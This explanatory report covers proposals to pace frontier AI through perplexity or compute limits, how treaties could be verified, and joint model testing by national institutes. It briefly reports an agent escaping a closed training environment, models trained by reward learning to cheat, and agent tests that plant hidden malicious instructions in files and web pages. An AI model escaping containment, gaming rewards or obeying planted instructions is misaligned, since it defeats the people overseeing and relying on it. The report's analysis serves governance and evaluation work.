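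Amodei's call did not specify what to measure, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for comparing developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". The commitment would hold until people understood the models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Developers would also agree on ways to check each other's safety claims.

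Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into company policy eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and those limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI also points to its own pause in September, when it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. It says the pause hurt its competitive position.

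As Constantin notes, the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a "way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the text so far, because a company can't break a limit that has no number, but it is too harsh on the principle. A threshold tied to whether people can still monitor a model could stop a company in practice.

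### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next one. To measure its perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

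and perplexity is e raised to that number. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 4.61 / 4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.58 and a perplexity of 1.8. Because lower scores are better, a limit on perplexity sets a minimum score that no developer may go below.

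OpenAI measures its models on its own unpublished source code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

METR used this record to calculate how quickly the scores were changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models, leaving out an internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that set a floor at 0.70 would have little time to work out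 how to enforce it.

The steep line covers less than a year and may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the data, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Capability indexes show no similar break. METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch, but *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis. If gw is right, a limit has a different problem, because the score can barely change for two years and then drop within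 months.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

First, loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

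| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A floor of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern over a longer period, saying that GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better at predicting text.

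The second drawback is that a developer can change the score by changing how it trains or tests the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. If its log-perplexity on the other tokens is 0.76, its overall score is 0.95, which is worse than GPT-4's. The model could still do almost any work, but it would pass a limit meant to stop it.

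Finally, a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because a model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat when cheating earns them. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then advance quickly once the limit loosened.

The first objection rules out using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. He also wanted "other measurements", and according to Larsen and colleagues, he acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals, and could be part of a better system. A cap on total training compute would cover some of what perplexity misses if it included reinforcement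 learning, as California's definition does. Perplexity would in turn reflect the efficiency gains that make a compute cap less effective over time. Even together, the two limits would not stop companies from improving reinforcement learning with the same compute.

Kaplan prefers to use several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These track the danger more directly, but Anthropic's own experience shows how hard the last one is to measure. Kaplan's set is probably better for two companies that broadly trust each other's engineers, but two hostile governments might prefer a cruder number that leaves less to argue about.

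### Could two states read the same score?

Perplexity is less objective than it looks because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If a second model splits the four-token text above into five tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, its log-perplexity is 0.92 instead of 1.15. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they also need to test every model on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

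Aldia and Berun would need a text that neither side's developers had seen. If Berun's developers got it in advance, they could train their model to predict that text badly so that the model appeared to be above the floor. If Aldia kept the text secret, Berun would have to let Aldia's inspectors run the model, or both would have to trust a sealed machine.

When a Chinese company publishes the weights of a pretrained model, American testers can download them and measure the model's perplexity without asking permission. Chinese testers cannot do this with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States would therefore have to offer access that Chinese companies already provide for the models they publish.

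### Company limits at the border

Competitors that agree to slow their products' progress also risk breaking competition law. The EU's founding treaty prohibits companies from agreeing to limit "technical development". China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology, and the US Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

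A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. European and Chinese law allow exemptions for agreements with wider benefits, but the companies would have to show that theirs qualified.

The risk is smaller if each company chooses its own limit and publishes it, which is how Kaplan reads Pachocki's proposal. It is smallest if a government orders the limit, because the companies are then obeying a law rather than agreeing with each other. Congress could also exempt an agreement, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for some voluntary, government-sponsored agreements. An American exemption would not bind regulators in Brussels or Beijing, however. Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity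 could further the White House accord, but the terms that Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* include no cap.

The six companies that signed the accord and the two that exchanged loss curves are all American. Yet a common floor would barely restrict Chinese developers at first. If the floor were just below the best American score, American companies would have to stop almost at once, while Chinese companies could keep improving for months until they reached it. This resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The limit would therefore appeal more to Chinese companies than to American ones, which would give up their lead before knowing whether the Chinese companies would stop at the floor.

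If one company then left, it could gain a lot quickly. At the rate METR calculated, four months of progress would lower its log-perplexity by 0.05, most of the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. The other companies' threat to resume would deter this only if they noticed the departure in time. They could hardly sue, because a voluntary promise gives them little to enforce and a contract might itself break competition law. Congress could order an American company to stop, but only Beijing could order a Chinese company to do so.

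## Checking that the other side complies

An order from Beijing to a Chinese company would reassure Washington only if Americans could check that the company had obeyed it. Aldia and Berun have the same problem. Suppose they have agreed to their original limit, which bars anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A limit on compute at least gives inspectors something physical to look for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier training requires huge amounts of computing hardware, and that the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

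*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides Aldia's task into four questions. Did the training runs that Berun declared happen as described? Did they stay within the limit? Did Berun use its known data centres for anything else? Does Berun have data centres that it hasn't declared? If Berun wants to cheat, it will do so where Aldia is least likely to notice, so Aldia's overall chance of catching Berun is roughly its chance of catching it on the question Aldia answers worst.

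### Counting the chips

Berun starts by declaring who owns each large group of AI chips, where it is and what it contains. Inspectors compare this declaration with a chip registry, a list that records each chip's path from the factory to a data centre.

A registry of new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

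Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with legal powers could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder has traceable owners, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

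Inspectors must also know that a registered chip has stayed where it should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ways of checking this that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls, and suggests that they could later be used for an international agreement. The most promising new method measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. The method is cheap and reveals little else about the data centre, but it can't locate a chip that is still in a crate or a warehouse.

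In-person inspections are the best-established check. Inspectors read serial numbers, compare them with the registry and test whether the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. Inspectors who visit in person can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of deceiving inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China.

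### Looking for undeclared data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. In the one open study they rely on, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

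Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. But 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

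A high cap is therefore much easier to check than a low one, though it allows more dangerous models. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, 1,000 chips would take about 230 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a site that satellites would probably miss could break Aldia and Berun's agreement in that time. The same site would need 63 years to reach 10²⁷, the cap in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed. To reach it in 230 days, Berun would have to hide 100,000 chips.

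Scher and colleagues chose the other side of this trade-off. Their draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach that limit, which is reassuring, but no satellite could find a cluster that small. The treaty would depend almost entirely on the registry and on people who know where the chips are.

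If the registry records every new chip, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. A registry would therefore be useful years before anyone signs a treaty.

### Checking what the chips did

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each alone could in principle be enough to answer all four of Aldia's questions, so using several would provide backup.

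| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed records of the work a chip did | Basic versions exist, with a poor security record |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Small pilots; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of work that nobody declared | Meters exist, but the methods of analysis are incomplete |
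| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Usable now |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, satellite images | States already have it |

Records from inside the chip would be the most precise. But Aldia would have to trust hardware that Berun operates and may have designed. Researchers with small budgets have also repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

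External devices avoid some of these problems because states could add them to existing chips and inspect them together beforehand. A tap on the connection between two servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample of the data. Full coverage might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

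Inspectors can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model's weights during training. An inspector picks a snapshot at random, runs the declared program on the declared data from that point, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. If 5 per cent of the intervals between snapshots in Berun's record were false, 60 random repeats would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In a run with 10,000 intervals, those repeats would need less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

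An honest developer's results may not match exactly, however, because chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the answer. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of a violation. Carefully forged records are a greater concern. Baker and colleagues list many tests that could expose them, but researchers have tried only some of these, and a government has more resources for forgery than an academic team.

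Repeating a declared run also can't show that the chips did nothing else. For that, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the time the chips were active with the time their declared work should have taken. Suppose power meters show that 10,000 chips in Berun ran throughout a 30-day month, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and inspectors assume that efficient training achieves half of that. Berun declared a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The declared work explains

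9 × 10²⁴ / (0.5 × 3.6 × 10¹⁸) = 5 million chip-hours.

The other 2.2 million chip-hours would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Three such months would exceed the cap.

But Berun's software may simply be slow. If its chips achieved 40 per cent of their maximum instead of the assumed 50, the declared run would have taken 6.25 million chip-hours, which would explain most of the gap. According to Baker and colleagues, rates range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. Aldia could offer to help Berun's engineers reach the assumed rate, though it might not want to make a rival's training more efficient.

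Engineers have started to build some of this. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification tools on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including the failures. These are sensible experiments, but a rack holds at most dozens of chips, and a frontier training run may use 100,000.

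*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The effort has been small so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known design based on network taps, and expected between $2 million and $10 million more for related hardware in 2025. Together, these sums are a small fraction of the cost of one leading model.

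### Whistleblowers and spies

People are the easiest source of evidence, because a large secret project needs many of them and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and neither list includes most of the people who built and ran the data centres.

Baker and colleagues suggest that Berun regularly send all relevant employees to a private meeting at an office the inspectors control, so that nobody attracts suspicion by going. The treaty could limit what the inspectors may ask. Paying whistleblowers also helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in an authoritarian state would also need a way out of the country, and asylum for the whole family.

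Intelligence agencies don't need Berun's cooperation. But their evidence is harder to use in public, because showing it may expose the source, and a third country may suspect that Aldia invented it. All human sources will also become less valuable as AI systems take over the work, because a project that once required hundreds of engineers may soon need only a few managers and some maintenance staff.

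### Judging a suspected breach

Suppose Aldia's inspectors report the 2.2 million unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask Berun to explain, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If Berun's answer is unconvincing, inspectors could repeat more of the declared run, interview the engineers and take more measurements at that site. They could then ask to read code that the treaty normally keeps confidential. In an extreme case they could demand that Berun switch the data centre off while they investigate, and Aldia could impose partial penalties before it had proof.

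Each step takes time, and Gan found that the response window shrinks as compute grows during a pause, so a slow investigation may end too late. But a quick accusation is more likely to be wrong. If inspectors checked 100 data centres every month and each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would wrongly suspect about one site a month.

Aldia must also decide whom to blame. A company may have broken the rule without its government's knowledge, or a customer may have misled the company that rented out the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest judging this by who reported the problem. Berun's government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so its silence would count against it. This presumption is reasonable but may be unfair to a government with few inspectors. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security struggles with a small budget and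 outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

### Why limits on research are harder to check

A cap on training becomes less restrictive as methods improve, so some proposals also restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and automatic review of developers' code.

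Much research needs little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have found around half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s can do that many operations in about three days. Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

Research is also harder to define than a training run. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but they would have to judge whether an experiment is meant to improve a general-purpose model or a permitted medical one. The result of an experiment may be an idea that somebody can remember and take abroad.

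Monitoring large clusters can still help, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. A secret team would eventually want to test its methods on thousands of chips, and most clusters that large would be monitored. Scher therefore considers it especially useful to review the programs that run on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. These reviews wouldn't stop the small experiments, but they would make the results harder to use.

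The number of people to watch is also manageable for now, in the tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The guess is speculative, and it matters less if AI systems do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, so a ban on research depends on finding hidden chips, which is also the weakest part of checking a training cap.

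Checks on research would also intrude much further into people's lives. Software that monitors scientists' computers for forbidden experiments could help a government watch those scientists for other reasons. Scher acknowledges the danger of political repression and damage to legitimate research. A treaty could well start with a cap on large training runs, which affects a few dozen companies.

### The right to enter

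Inside Aldia, an inspector who suspects a company can get a warrant, and the police will enforce it. Some regulators already have inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and operators can't remove them.

Aldia's inspectors have no such power in Berun, where they can enter only the places Berun's government lets them. The United States may face a similar limit in enforcing its export law. It claims authority over American chips wherever they go, and can fine a foreign reseller who breaks the law. But according to Avellar and Grunewald, tracking chips through a foreign company may be impractical without an agreement with that company's government, since investigators would need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings.

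States can consent in advance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed to short-notice inspections of any facility on their territory, with no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, as Scher notes, so it is unclear how a powerful state would react. For AI, Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. A treaty could also treat a refusal as a breach in itself, so that Aldia wouldn't have to prove what was inside the facility, though it still wouldn't know.

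Military sites would cause the worst disputes. Barnett expects states may refuse to let foreigners into military data centres or secret research programmes, even if they are complying with the agreement. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites, which shows that deep distrust doesn't rule out such inspections.

### When proof gives away secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states have a deeper reason to refuse inspectors, because the transparency that proves their compliance can also make them less secure. Inspectors who can confirm that Berun has no forbidden weapons may also learn where its permitted ones are and how to destroy them. If Aldia needs to see more than Berun can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms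 race.

AI makes this conflict worse in some ways. A full record of a training run includes the weights, the data and the methods, which a rival would want to steal. A map of data centres would also show a rival where to attack. Baker and colleagues think the map is the smaller problem, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A technical solution is to run the check on a computer that processes the secret data but outputs only the result. One way to do this is Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that lets several parties pool encrypted data for one agreed program. The British AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Another way is to use a jointly guarded computer room. Aldia supplies the machines and makes sure that they run the right test, while Berun guards the exits and controls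 what leaves. A yes-or-no result reveals almost nothing. Even an output of a few thousand characters would be too short to contain a frontier model's weights, although it could contain a valuable algorithm.

These methods work well for data centres that Berun has declared, provided that the hardware is secure, but much less well for sites it hasn't declared. To confirm that a military bunker contains no AI chips, an inspector has to look inside and may see whatever else is there. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore applies most strongly to the search for hidden chips, which is already the hardest part of verification.

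### What a state can show without a treaty

A government can also try to reassure a rival on its own. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make a preventive attack against it less likely by convincing other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise covers how a state uses AI and would let it keep building stronger models, so it would do little to reassure a rival that mainly fears someone will lose control of one.

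A public promise works if breaking it would do the leaders who made it more harm than good. Leaders who break their word may lose support at home or trust abroad, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would outweigh the chance to dominate the world. The leaders may also be replaced, or want different things once they have the power. A stronger approach is to make the hostile act difficult or impossible in advance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The measures they discuss range from writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that govern a model's behaviour to building hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities.

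Patell and Guest accept that fully reassuring a rival would be very hard if it were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. But real governments are less certain, and modest reassurance might be enough to make an attack seem not worth the risk.

Aldia could also invite foreign inspectors into one of its data centres. It could prove that a particular run took place as described, or that certain chips spent a month serving existing models. Proving that no forbidden run took place anywhere is much harder, because Aldia would have to account for all its chips. A voluntary demonstration would still give both countries practice with the equipment and show which requests their security services refuse.

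### Whether the chance to build verification may close

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Some obstacles would be reversible, since a state that refuses inspections can later allow them, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that someone has learned to defeat. Barnett rates others as almost impossible to undo, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The spread of chips to unknown owners falls in between, because governments could recover some of the chips at great cost.

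Compliance would be harder to check if an agreement came after models that can do AI research already existed. The agreement would have to control the few chips needed to run such a model as well as the many needed to train one, so inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than satellites can detect. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up research considerably, so this problem may arise soon.

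Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. Some trends also help inspectors. The most important sites will be easy to find as long as the strongest models need ever larger data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could block a capability for ever, because chips and methods keep improving. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while societies prepare defences against capabilities that will later be widely available.

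There is a case for some early steps whether or not Barnett is right about a halt. Barnett recommends that governments find existing stocks of chips, require location checks in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. The first two would also help the United States enforce the export controls it already has. China may be harder to persuade, because it could reasonably suspect that location checks in American chips were meant to enforce those controls rather than to prepare for a treaty.

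## Joint testing by national institutes

Barnett's early steps deal with chips. A state that wants to limit dangerous models also needs to know what a model can do, and its testers must get the same results as other states' testers. The Network is the most direct attempt so far to bring national institutions together to do this. Governments agreed to create it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

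In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the new Network as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and suggested that Chinese universities or individual researchers could join as associates or observers. In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members, which include the United States but not China, although these are the two countries whose developers matter most.

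In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and says that wider use of AI depends on public trust. *Safer together*, a 2024 article by the think tank The Future Society, quotes the original mission as "to promote the safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI". The new name describes the members' measurement work but not its purpose.

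### One model, three scores

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes held the first joint exercise, testing Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare methods rather than learn anything new about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two of the tests.

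| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. After they aligned these settings, the scores nearly matched.

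The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up an answer. No team made a mistake, but their scores differed because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 80, only the American testers would have found a violation. A government that wanted its own company's model to pass could therefore put less effort into the test without falsifying anything.

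The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so the members decided they needed more native speakers.

### Ten languages and a copyright dispute

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were as safe in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether different computing set-ups changed the results. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable.

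*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models in English and other languages. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English, though both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. A third model also graded the answers, and disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of those in Japanese and 15 per cent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. It often accepted answers that gave harmful advice after an opening warning.

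Some disagreements came from differences in national law. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work. Canada's reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for anything illegal there. In Britain the copyright lasts until the end of 2035, so two competent institutes could correctly grade the same answer differently.

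Britain led separate tests of Mistral Large's hacking ability, using a public benchmark and one that France had developed. This time the members agreed on software and instructions beforehand, which made the results quicker to review. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat either set of results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

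### Testing agents

In the third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, nine members tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page with a malicious instruction hidden in it. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and completed the innocent ones safely.

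*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller one. These rates reflect both safety and competence. Canada's reviewers found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and attributed this to the models being worse at using the tools in Farsi. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

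Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two other models (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). They began with the same settings and then changed them one at a time. Neither changing the instructions nor removing a tool made a significant difference to the results, which varied more by chance from one attempt to the next. On one benchmark, a model attempted each of 79 tasks ten times and solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others, so an inspector who ran each task only once could easily get a misleading result.

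Faults in the test environment also appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Mistakes like these make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Even the joint report contains unresolved differences. Canada's section gives the larger model an English pass rate of 57 per cent, while France's gives 60. The statistical analysis found that Model E got worse as testers increased the randomness of its answers and that Model F did not, but the report's key findings reverse the two models. These are small errors in a research report, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would use them to contest the accusation.

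### Who ran the tests

Taking part did not enable every member to test a model alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each institute's role in all three exercises and finds that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, including some on phishing, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain this. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

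In the third exercise, the automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice such problems in Kiswahili but did not control the graders. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal". That seems too strong. The hacking tests in the third exercise used software CAISI had written, and CAISI hosted the next meeting five months later. The United States has stayed involved in setting methods, though it did not join the most recent published test.

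### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before designing it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Testers should try to get a model's best performance if they want to know what it can do, or its usual performance if they want to know how it will behave in everyday use. They should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. They should also make the main findings clear to non-specialists, give the uncertainty in their results, and consider different languages and cultures.

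The members did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Without one, two institutes could agree on a score but not on whether it mattered. The members also left open what to test first when money is short, how much to reveal about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

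Five months later, at a meeting in Seoul, they completed their first detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. An evaluator with 100 questions, for example, might examine two to five by hand, use 70 to 80 to adjust the instructions and settings, and keep the rest unseen for the final score, to avoid tuning the test to the questions that count. But with only 25 questions in the final set, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the evaluator could not tell whether the model was above or below a limit of 85 per cent.

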